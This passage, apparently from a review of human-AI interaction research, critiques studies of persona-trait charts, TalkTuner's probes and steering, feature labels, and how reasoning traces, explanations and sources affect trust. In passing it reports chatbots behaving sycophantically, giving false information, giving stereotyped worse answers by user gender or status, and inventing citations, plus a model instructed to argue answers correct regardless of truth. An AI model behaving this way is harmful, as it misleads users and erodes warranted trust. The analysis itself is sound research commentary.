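A high R² also doesn't show that zero is in the right place. If ordinary, balanced instructions score 2.5 for sycophancy in the example above, a chatbot that scores 2 is slightly less sycophantic than usual, but the chart still shows it as 40% sycophantic. R² would be the same wherever the scores started, because it only measures whether they rise in step with the requested level.

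Users could also make mistakes by reading each wedge separately. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, examines inducing two traits at once and distinguishes pairs in which both traits stay strong from pairs in which one suppresses the other or both weaken. The audit involves adding persona vectors to a model rather than reading scores from it, but it suggests that a chatbot with two long wedges may not show both traits.

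### Testing the chart on 80 people

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States to design a chatbot that would offer emotional support in difficult times. After writing its instructions, participants predicted where the chatbot would fall on each of the eight pairs of traits, using a scale from 0 to 10. They also said how much they trusted it. Then 42 of them saw the chart, while the rest saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone could talk to the chatbot for ten minutes and revise the instructions.

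People's predictions differed significantly from the persona scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The sixteenth trait, "toxic", never appeared in the scores. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Nine of the 11 differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the traits come in opposite pairs, so placing a chatbot too close to "honest" could count as an error on both honesty and sycophancy.

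It is less clear that people were wrong about their chatbots. Their predictions rose and fell with the scores for every trait (the correlation for empathy was 0.68), so they had a fair idea of which instructions would score higher. They misjudged the level of the scores, but they had no way to know how the researchers had set the scale. Karny and colleagues also warn that converting coarse answers to the chart's scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

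Participants made their predictions before they saw the chart, so the predictions could not show whether it helped. The researchers compared the predictions with the persona scores, so asking participants to predict again after they saw the chart would mainly have tested whether they could read it. Participants did not have to predict a reply or any other behaviour.

The comparisons between people with and without the chart came from questionnaires and from records of what they did. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chart had no effect.

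| Measure | Without chart | With chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the chat, out of 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |
| Change in trust since before the chart | | | .437 |
| Self-rated ability to predict unintended behaviour | | | .525 |
| Self-rated ability to predict harmful behaviour | | | .440 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character, out of 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
| Versions of the instructions | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
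| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |

Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust. At the end, people who saw the chart trusted their chatbots 0.46 standard deviations more than people who didn't, but they had already trusted them about 0.29 standard deviations more before it appeared, by our calculation from the published test statistics. The earlier gap could easily have been due to chance, but it accounts for much of the final gap, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The final gap was also the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons, and it would not be significant after correcting for that number of comparisons.

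If the chart did raise trust, the added trust seems undeserved. People had expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the scores indicated, so many of those who believed the chart should have trusted their chatbots less or rewritten the instructions. But people with the chart made about as many revisions as people without it, and their finished chatbots had similar scores. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

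Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most reasonable instructions for a support chatbot produce something acceptable. They also propose prompts that make people think harder about the chart. Some participants wanted more than ten minutes, and problems with companion chatbots tend to emerge over weeks or months. The chatbot also ran on a model with about three billion weights, far smaller than the leading models of 2025, so the vectors and people's reactions to its replies may not carry over to larger models.

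A few comments hint that the chart might prove useful in a better test. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that this "wasn't prioritized", and then got false information from the chatbot. The chart gave an accurate warning in this case, but this is only one person's account, and truthfulness was the trait with the weakest validation.

Karny and colleagues published the study at a conference in 2026, with the same main results. In an interview for MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn said the findings showed that "transparency alone is not enough".

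### A chart that changes during the conversation

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, the same researchers (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) then tested whether it helps to update the chart as people chat. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six pairs of traits. They recalculated each score after every user message, just before the chatbot replied. The interface also plotted each trait's history and flagged the trait that had changed most.

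The formula for the score changed to divide by |b|² instead of |b|. In the example above, the score would be 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 instead of 2. The finished chart stays the same, because the highest possible score shrinks by the same factor and the rescaling cancels the change.

The validation was stronger, although the researchers still compared scores with the level that the instructions asked for. R² was at least 0.90 for all six pairs, based on 100 sets of instructions for each. Three people also rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were on average within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale.

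They tested whether scores moved during simulated conversations. A message designed to bring out empathy raised an ordinary assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A message designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not make the model more sycophantic or the score did not detect the change, and the simulation cannot show which.

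In the experiment, 246 participants each chatted with two chatbots for ten minutes. One was an assistant and the other was willing to play any character the user proposed. Nobody saw a chart with the first chatbot they used. With the second, 81 people saw no chart, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the instructions alone, and 80 saw the updating one. Participants rated the chatbot's traits before and after each chat. The researchers measured what they call calibration error, the typical distance between each person's ratings and the model's internal scores.

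People with either chart had a lower calibration error than people without one. Before the chat, the difference was 0.49 standard deviations. After the chat, it was 0.36 when the researchers compared people's ratings with the average score over the conversation. On that measure, people with the updating chart also had a lower error than people with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. The updating chart had no significant advantage when the researchers used the scores at the start or end of the conversation instead.

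These results show that people can read the chart. When people gave their ratings before the chat, the chart beside the form showed the same scores that the researchers used to mark those ratings. Karny and colleagues call these ratings mainly a comprehension check. They argue that the ratings after the chat required more than copying, because people had to judge the whole conversation and no single chart showed the average. But someone with the updating chart could estimate that average from the history on the screen, without learning anything about how the chatbot behaved.

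The charts may also have helped by teaching people the scale. Suppose a chatbot's scores all fall between −0.3 and 0.3. Someone without a chart who gets the direction of every trait right but answers 0.8 or −0.8 will have a large calibration error. Someone who has seen the chart's short wedges will give smaller numbers and have a smaller error, even if he knows no more about which chatbot flatters.

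Calibration error measures a misunderstanding of the chatbot only if the internal scores describe its behaviour better than people do. After ten minutes of conversation with the first chatbot, when nobody had a chart, people's ratings were further from the scores than before. For the assistant, the error rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's text does not reveal its underlying behaviour. It could equally mean that people learned what the chatbot was like and the scores described it poorly.

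Two participants illustrate the problem. One asked for advice on making friends and narrating audiobooks, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative after every message. The researchers count this as the largest possible miss, but note that the replies read as supportive on the surface. For someone who wants support, a supportive reply may be the behaviour that matters. The other participant saw a fixed chart showing slight empathy but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The updated scores, hidden from the participant, had indeed turned negative. No independent judges rated the conversations, so we cannot tell which case is more typical.

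Among people who never saw a chart, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, and confidence that they could predict it rose by 0.41 points. People who saw a chart showed no significant increase in either. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts tempered overconfidence. This is plausible, but a significant rise in only one group does not establish that the groups differed, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Still, the results give little support to the earlier finding that a chart makes people trust a chatbot more.

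### Showing users what the chatbot assumes about them

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a Harvard chatbot interface with a panel showing the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can check these estimates, change them and have the chatbot answer again. TalkTuner used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open model from Meta.

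TalkTuner reads the guesses with linear probes. A linear probe is a small formula that estimates one fact from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x · θ))

Here x is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights. If the activations are (2, 1) and the weights are (1, −1), the total is 1 and the probability is 73%. Finding a persona vector only takes a subtraction, but a probe has to be trained by adjusting its weights until the probabilities fit a large set of labelled examples.

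Chen and colleagues had no suitable collection of real conversations, so they had language models generate 13,900 by playing users of a given age, gender, education or status. To read the chatbot's guess about a user, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and applied the probes to the activations at the end of that sentence. The best probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the invented conversations held out from training.

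The guesses were less accurate with real people. Nineteen participants, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a picture of them at all, or that the picture was so accurate.

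But this group was unusually easy to guess. All 19 were adults with degrees, and 11 were women. A display that labelled every user an adult, college-educated woman would have been correct about 86% of the time, assuming neither of the two participants over 35 was older than 64. The 78% is therefore weak evidence of how well the probes would do with a more varied group. Averaged over all turns, the probes were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

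The probe can be wrong about a user but still match how the chatbot treats them. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. In one case, the panel showed a man that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. For predicting the chatbot, this match matters more than whether the probe is right about the user, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how often such cases occurred or ask participants to predict any answers.

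### Changing the model's guesses

When a user sets a guess by hand, TalkTuner shifts the model's activations in the matching direction while the model writes its answer. In the earlier two-number example, moving (2, 1) five units in the direction of (3, 4) gives (5, 5), and the score rises from 2 to 7.

Chen and colleagues tested whether changing the model's guess about the user changed its answers. They used 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the model towards a different kind of user each time, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its kind of user. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time. To push the model, they used probes trained on its activations at the end of the user's message. The separate probes that read the model's guesses changed the answers less reliably, with success rates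 of 80% to 93%. The display and the controls therefore use different directions, and setting a guess to 100% may not put the model in the same state as when it becomes that confident by itself.

Changing a user attribute sometimes had subtle effects. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. A participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary after making the same change. Three people found that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Nearly half of the participants found a biased response.

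Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were correct. One said that a chatbot with "a correct opinion on me" would also know what they were looking for. But trust often fell when people found that the answers were stereotyped. A woman who got better answers when the chatbot treated her as a man said it felt as though it had put "an extra filter" over what it told her.

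Both reactions make some sense. People know their own age and gender, so they can tell whether a chatbot's guess is right, but they can't check from experience whether a chatbot is 40% sycophantic. However, a correct guess is only weak evidence of good advice, because a chatbot may identify its user as a woman and give her a worse answer for that reason.

The controls provide better evidence because they let users test how the chatbot's answers depend on who it thinks is asking. A user who asks the same question with the control set to male and then to female sees how the answer changes, which is what she needs to know to predict how the chatbot will treat other people. If the difference is real, she is right to trust the chatbot less. But each of these discoveries came from one person comparing a few answers, and forcing the change may have exaggerated the difference in how the chatbot would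 treat men and women it had identified for itself.

The findings on trust come from what 19 people said during and after using TalkTuner, in a study with no comparison group. Participants strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00), but five were uncomfortable that the chatbot was judging them, and seven worried about privacy. Some also wanted a bias that suited them. For example, the man who was offered dresses would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for men. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites TalkTuner as its example of an interface that shows users a model's internals and lets them steer it.

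### How the wording of a label changes what people expect

Even an accurate reading of a model's activations will mislead people if they misunderstand its label. Chatbot users see labels in everyday words, such as "sycophantic", with a short definition. Researchers who study internal features often need longer descriptions, because many features correspond to patterns that have no existing name. They usually get these descriptions by giving a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and asking it what the passages have in common.

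*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions of features in ordinary English with descriptions in a compact notation. For example, one feature of the small language model GPT-2 activates on a time followed by "p.m.". It is written `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, where "field" matches anything in the named category and "symbol" matches the exact characters given.

Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and subtracted the feature's activation on the near miss from its highest activation on the other three. A large difference meant the expert could distinguish what activates the feature from similar text that doesn't. Experts did at least as well with the notation on 9 of the 12 features.

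The English descriptions often failed because they included too much information. One feature activated on variants of "expected to", and its description added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. An expert offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss because it doesn't anticipate anything, but the feature activated strongly. Another expert read a description of the "p.m." feature as covering any time in the evening and left out "p.m."

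The notation sometimes left out useful detail. For a feature that responds to days of the week in full sentences, it gave only the category, so many experts wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The English description included specific events, which led people to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

Unlike the chatbot studies, this experiment scored participants' answers against what the network did. But every participant had a description, so the experiment compared two wordings and couldn't measure a simulation gain. Boggust and colleagues also chose features that had accurate descriptions of both types, and they say measuring the benefit statistically would require a larger study. Knowing when a feature will activate is also far from enough to predict what the model will write.

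A label for a chatbot's trait can mislead. "Sycophantic" alone may make a designer think of compliments, when the greater danger is that the chatbot will agree with a bad plan. A definition that gives compliments as an example could reinforce that impression.

### An experiment that would test prediction directly

Before recruiting anyone, researchers could check whether the scores predict behaviour. They could collect instructions that real people have written and run each chatbot several times through the same conversations, including one in which a user says he is quitting his job tomorrow. Judges who see neither the instructions nor the scores would then rate whether each reply flatters or warns the user. If the scores are unrelated to those ratings, even people who understand the chart well cannot use it to predict this behaviour.

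If the scores do predict behaviour, participants could look at the instructions for two chatbots and say which is more likely to warn the man. Choosing between two chatbots avoids confusion about the scale, and guesses would be right 50% of the time. The chart should favour the wrong chatbot as often in these pairs as it does in practice. If the test used only pairs where the chart is right, seeing the chart would almost certainly improve participants' accuracy.

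Researchers would assign people at random to one of five displays:

| Display | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | How well people predict without help |
| Instructions and the chart | The simulation gain from the chart |
| Instructions and a similar chart made by a language model that only reads the instructions | Whether the activations add anything to the text |
| Instructions and a chart that belongs to another chatbot | Whether any chart at all raises trust |
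| Instructions and sample replies to other messages | Whether the chart is better than a short trial of the chatbot |

The chart could stay on screen during the test because the researchers would mark predictions against the chatbots' replies, not the scores on the chart.

Suppose people choose correctly 60% of the time with only the instructions, 72% with the chart, and 71% with the chart based on text. The simulation gain would be 12 points, but only one point would come from looking inside the model. A company could then offer nearly the same help for any chatbot without access to its activations. If people chose correctly 80% of the time after seeing sample replies, designers would do better to spend their time testing the chatbot.

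Participants should also say how much they trust each chatbot and decide whether to release it or revise its instructions. Researchers would need roughly 120 people for each display to have a good chance of detecting effects as large as those in the 2026 study. If the chart works as intended, people who see it should place more trust in the chatbots that warn the man and less in those that flatter him, and should revise the flattering chatbots' instructions more often. If trust rises equally for both kinds of chatbot, or rises just as much when the chart belongs to another chatbot, the increase has nothing to do with what the chart shows.

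## What displayed reasoning and sources do to trust and reliance

Many chatbot users can read a model's written reasoning or follow links to its sources, but few see a chart of its activations. Language models reason in writing mainly because it improves their answers. Developers increasingly reuse that text as an explanation for users, according to *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026). However, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the original text.

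Reading a model's reasoning could help people spot a mistake, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. Several experiments have tested which happens.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers in a preregistered experiment. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. Participants studied ten past candidates and the firm's decision on each, then judged 20 new ones. For each new candidate, they made an initial decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but never learned which of their decisions were correct.

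Participants then judged another 20 candidates with a third rating, personality fit, which represented what a manager might learn by meeting a candidate. Gemini never received this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

Personality fit mattered more than either of the other ratings. In the formula Chen and colleagues used to generate the correct decisions, raising personality fit from 1 to 5 multiplies the odds of a hire by about 400, compared with about 120 for experience and 55 for education. They chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the third rating and less accurate than people who had it.

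One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw one paragraph of reasoning before each recommendation, and a third saw three paragraphs.

| Measure | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, two ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, three ratings | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the third rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

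In the table, every difference from the group that saw no reasoning is statistically significant except the one for brief reasoning in the first row (p = .053). Chen and colleagues call agreement "trust", but it measures reliance.

People in all three groups used the third rating when they had it, agreeing with the AI less and making better decisions. But agreement fell by 11.5 points in the group that saw no reasoning and by only about 9 points in the two groups that saw some, and three paragraphs of reasoning had about the same effect as one.

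### Why the same reasoning can help and then hurt

Accepting more of an AI's advice helps only if the AI is right often enough when it disagrees with the person. In the first half of the experiment, the person and the AI had the same two ratings, and the AI was better at finding the pattern in the past decisions, so it was right in most disagreements. If it was right in 70% of them, ten extra switches to its answer would produce four more correct decisions on average. In the second half, people knew more than the AI, so it was wrong in most disagreements. Ten extra switches would then produce four more mistakes on average if the AI was right in only 30% of them. Reasoning that makes people slightly more willing to switch will therefore improve decisions in the first half and worsen them in the second, even if it influences people the same way in both.

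The AI's reasoning could not take the third rating, personality fit, into account. In one example, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. Its stated reason was that the firm had rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education. That was true, but a manager who knows the candidate scored 5 for personality fit should give that reason much less weight. The recommendation summarizes two ratings she can already see, and she still has to adjust it for the third.

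Worse decisions in the second half may not fully explain the smaller gains in accuracy. Chen and colleagues say that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, which left that group less room to improve. The agreement rates are stronger evidence of a problem, because people who saw reasoning relied on the AI more, even though they knew just as well as the others that it lacked an important fact.

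The reasoning on the screen was also more one-sided than Gemini's original. To produce the three-paragraph version, the researchers had a model rewrite the original as three reasons supporting the decision, in the first person, as if the AI were still working out what to do. The brief version had to end in a clear decision and could not call the case difficult, even though the evidence was not always clear. In a sample prompt the researchers published, the firm had hired one past candidate and rejected another with identical scores for education and experience.

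Chen and colleagues had suggested that reasoning might help people judge an AI because it naturally contains self-checks and signs of doubt, but their rewriting probably removed many of these. The results therefore apply best to polished summaries, which the researchers meant to imitate, and may not apply to raw reasoning traces.

### Do reasoning traces make people accept wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues did test raw traces. They asked high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, had correctly answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The graduates knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of their bonus for every misjudgment.

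The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five displays:

- Answer only.
- Reasoning trace: everything R1 wrote before its answer.
- Summary: a shorter version of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini.
- One-sided explanation: an argument by another model, DeepSeek V3, that the answer was correct. V3 had instructions to argue this whether or not it was true.
- Two-sided explanation: V3's reasons why the answer might be correct, followed by reasons why it might be incorrect.

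Their main measure is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
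| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper also gives a slightly different set of figures for accuracy and for the share of right answers that people accepted (recall). Because half of the answers were right, we can calculate the acceptance of wrong answers from these two figures:

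wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the answer alone, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 53.3%. The same calculation gives 55.2% for the reasoning trace, 58.4% for the one-sided explanation and 46.9% for the two-sided one. Depending on which figures we use, the trace either left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged or raised it by about two points.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. For traces, this does not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, although they write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone.

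The paper's significance tests can't support the claim, because they compare each display only with the two-sided explanation and never compare the trace with the answer alone. If we treat every judgment as independent, the 95% range for the trace's effect is about 2 to 28 points on accepting right answers and about −14 to +14 points on accepting wrong ones. The true ranges are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments. The experiment therefore can't rule out that traces make people accept many more wrong answers, but it doesn't show that they do.

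One-sided explanations fit the claim somewhat better, since people who saw them accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. But acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about four points, well within the range of chance.

False trust can also fall without anyone getting better at rejecting wrong answers. With the trace, it fell by more than five points just because people accepted more right answers. It would fall further for any display if the model made fewer mistakes, so we can't compare it between studies whose models differ in accuracy.

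### Arguing for and against the answer

In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with traces and with two-sided explanations, and better with either than with the answer alone. Discrimination (d′, a signal detection measure) was about 0.57 with traces, 0.54 with two-sided explanations and 0.16 with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues nevertheless describe the two-sided explanation as the only display that genuinely improved this ability. It was the only display with which people both accepted clearly more right answers and rejected clearly more wrong ones than with the answer alone, by about seven points each. People shown traces were more willing to accept answers in general.

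People who saw both sides judged significantly more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = .032). They also accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided explanation (p = .017). Neither measure differed significantly between them and people who saw the trace. The gain over the answer alone is uncertain, since a simpler comparison in the paper gives a range of −2.6 to +17.0 points, which includes zero.

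On problems that people said they could not solve, false trust was 54.3% with the answer alone, 45.9% with the two-sided explanation and 43.9% with the trace. People depend most on the display for these problems, and the trace did at least as well on them as the two-sided explanation.

The content of the opposing argument probably matters a lot. In one example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. As reasons for doubt, V3 listed mistakes someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, integrating by parts incorrectly or forgetting to divide by two, but it had not found any of them in R1's answer. V3 could have written the same list for any problem of this type, so it gives people little reason to reject this particular answer. If R1 had forgotten to divide by two, though, the same list would have pointed to the error.

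A company that wants people to like its explanations would probably choose the one-sided explanation. In 83.0% of cases, people said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided explanation and 56.5% for the trace. But V3 wrote the one-sided explanation without seeing how R1 had reached the answer, so it could be a faithful account of R1's reasoning only by coincidence.

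### What makes a display useful as evidence

A display gives people a good reason to accept an answer only if it would have looked different had the answer been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds that the answer is right = odds before × (chance of this display with a right answer ÷ chance of this display with a wrong answer)

Suppose a model is right half the time, and that 80% of its right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones come with a source that supports them. Finding such a source multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four, which raises its chance of being right from 50% to 80%. Finding no such source divides the odds by four, which lowers the chance to 20%.

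If the model can write an equally convincing argument for any answer, the ratio is 1 and the chance of being right stays at 50%. Anyone who becomes more willing to accept the answer because of the argument has learned nothing about whether it is right. One-sided explanations carry this danger because the model produces an argument for the answer in every case. Chen and colleagues' three supporting reasons have the same weakness.

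Raw traces may contain a little more evidence. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they said the trace had helped them understand it, and 36% of the time when they said it hadn't. Calculating from the published rates, about 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with "unhelpful" ones. People's ratings were therefore somewhat related to accuracy, but their acceptance varied far more than the difference in accuracy justified. They also rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

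Developers can try to make the reasoning more useful for finding errors. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning traces meant to help people assess and correct a complex answer, rather than merely justify it.

### Errors that readers notice and errors that they miss

Even when reasoning contains an obvious flaw, it helps only people who notice the flaw. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this by adding errors to a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture and a short text about a social situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning had no errors, and the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself or mentioned something that was not in the picture or text.

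Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
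| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people caught contradictions and invented details, and trust was about a point lower in those groups. Missing steps were much harder to notice because, unlike contradictions, they aren't on the page, so people have to think of what the reasoning should have included. They may also assume the model left something out because it was too obvious to mention. When Park and colleagues examined the ordinary output of six models, missing steps were the most common error.

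People who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning with no errors, so the flawed reasoning evidently did little to lower their trust. Those who noticed an error gave an average of 1.99. Noticing it may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for mistakes.

The researchers asked all participants to look for an error. Chatbot users are rarely reminded to do this, so they may miss even more errors.

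In the hiring experiment, the reasoning also lacked the important rating for personality fit. The researchers had told participants this, but they still agreed with the AI more when they could read its reasoning. Knowing that something is missing may not be enough, since people also have to judge how much it should change the answer.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. A confident version used phrases such as "it is evident that", while a hedged version used words like "might" and "perhaps". They assigned the tone at random, so it carried no information about whether the reasoning contained an error. With a hedged tone, 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident one. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

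Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone discourages people from examining the reasoning. That may be right, but these percentages appear to include people who saw reasoning with no errors. A confident tone might therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at spotting real ones. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that some real errors went unreported.

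### Sources and inconsistencies

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and helped them rely appropriately on right ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

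An inconsistency in a model's explanation can be useful evidence because it isn't there to persuade anyone. If an explanation supports "yes" in its first sentence and "no" in its last, at least one of them must be wrong, and a person can see this without knowing the subject. However, some right answers come with inconsistent explanations, and the explanations for many wrong answers are consistent. Kim and colleagues note that language models can also give different responses to the same question, so people could look for disagreement between two responses as well as within one.

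Unlike an explanation, a source lets people compare the answer with something the model did not write. This helps only if the source is good. Kim and colleagues expect that junk sources and broken links would not help. Models also sometimes misrepresent what a real source contains or invent citations, which can look genuine until someone opens them.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested displays of information about an answer's sources. They used a system that searches a collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. For each of 30 questions, online workers compared a better answer, which drew on relevant passages, with a weaker one, which either covered only part of the topic or came from the language model's memory without any documents. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with added information and decided again.

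Depending on the question, the display listed the passages behind the better answer, linked each statement to a passage, or reported which aspects of the topic an answer had left out. Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Most of the other changes must have come from workers who had trusted both answers equally.

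Workers made this apparently big improvement with much of the checking already done for them. Under an answer without sources, Łajewska and Balog wrote that the response "has no traceable origin". They already knew which answer was weaker and wrote the labels to match, so workers did not have to open a source or find an unsupported claim. A commercial system would have to work out which answer was weaker, and its labels would sometimes be wrong. No group judged the pairs twice without any added information, so a second look may also explain part of the change.

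The result also depends heavily on a few people, since six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the comparisons. Even with the labels, the workers did not prefer the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Some liked the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others ignored sources on matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film, which seems reasonable.

One worker preferred an answer partly because its "quoted sources look authoritative", which is a reaction to the presence of sources rather than their content. If people respond this way, a model could gain their trust by adding citations to everything, and citations would no longer help them judge which answers are right.

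### Less trust, but no more editing

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a display that checks a model's answers in much finer detail. It breaks each answer into separate claims and looks for matching claims and evidence in a set of research papers. Clicking on a claim in the answer shows the matching evidence. The display also uses red cards to list relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. Most of Park and colleagues' participants failed to notice this type of omission.

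Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each did two writing tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with a more ordinary display that showed the source text behind a sentence. In both tasks they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on exploring Mars. They could also question the model about the papers.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept:

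reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

The reliance measure excludes common words such as "the". If a draft has 200 other words and someone replaces 50 of them, reliance is 1 − 50 ÷ 200 = 0.75.

| Measure | Ordinary sources | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
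| Confidence in the finished text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability of the display | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |

Trust was 0.44 standard deviations lower with PaperTrail than with the ordinary display, but people kept about as much of the model's draft. People who trusted the model more also tended to keep more of its text with the ordinary display (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no such relationship with PaperTrail (0.06).

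The lack of change in reliance is weak evidence that the display had no effect on it. With 26 people, the study was likely to detect an effect only if it was about half a standard deviation or larger. The researchers had also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as rushing, typing gibberish or giving up on a slow system. The measure counts edited words rather than corrected errors, so someone who fixes the one false number in a draft will score almost 1, while someone who rewrites the whole draft and adds new errors will score close to 0. Someone who checks the draft, finds nothing wrong and leaves it alone will score 1, despite having used the display as intended. One participant made no edits but used the time to ask questions that tested the model's answers.

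Still, participants' comments suggest that many saw problems they did not fix. More than half complained about the lack of time, and several found the display cluttered or slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint", and admitted spending less time than usual revising and checking the results.

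## When people check an explanation and when they simply believe it

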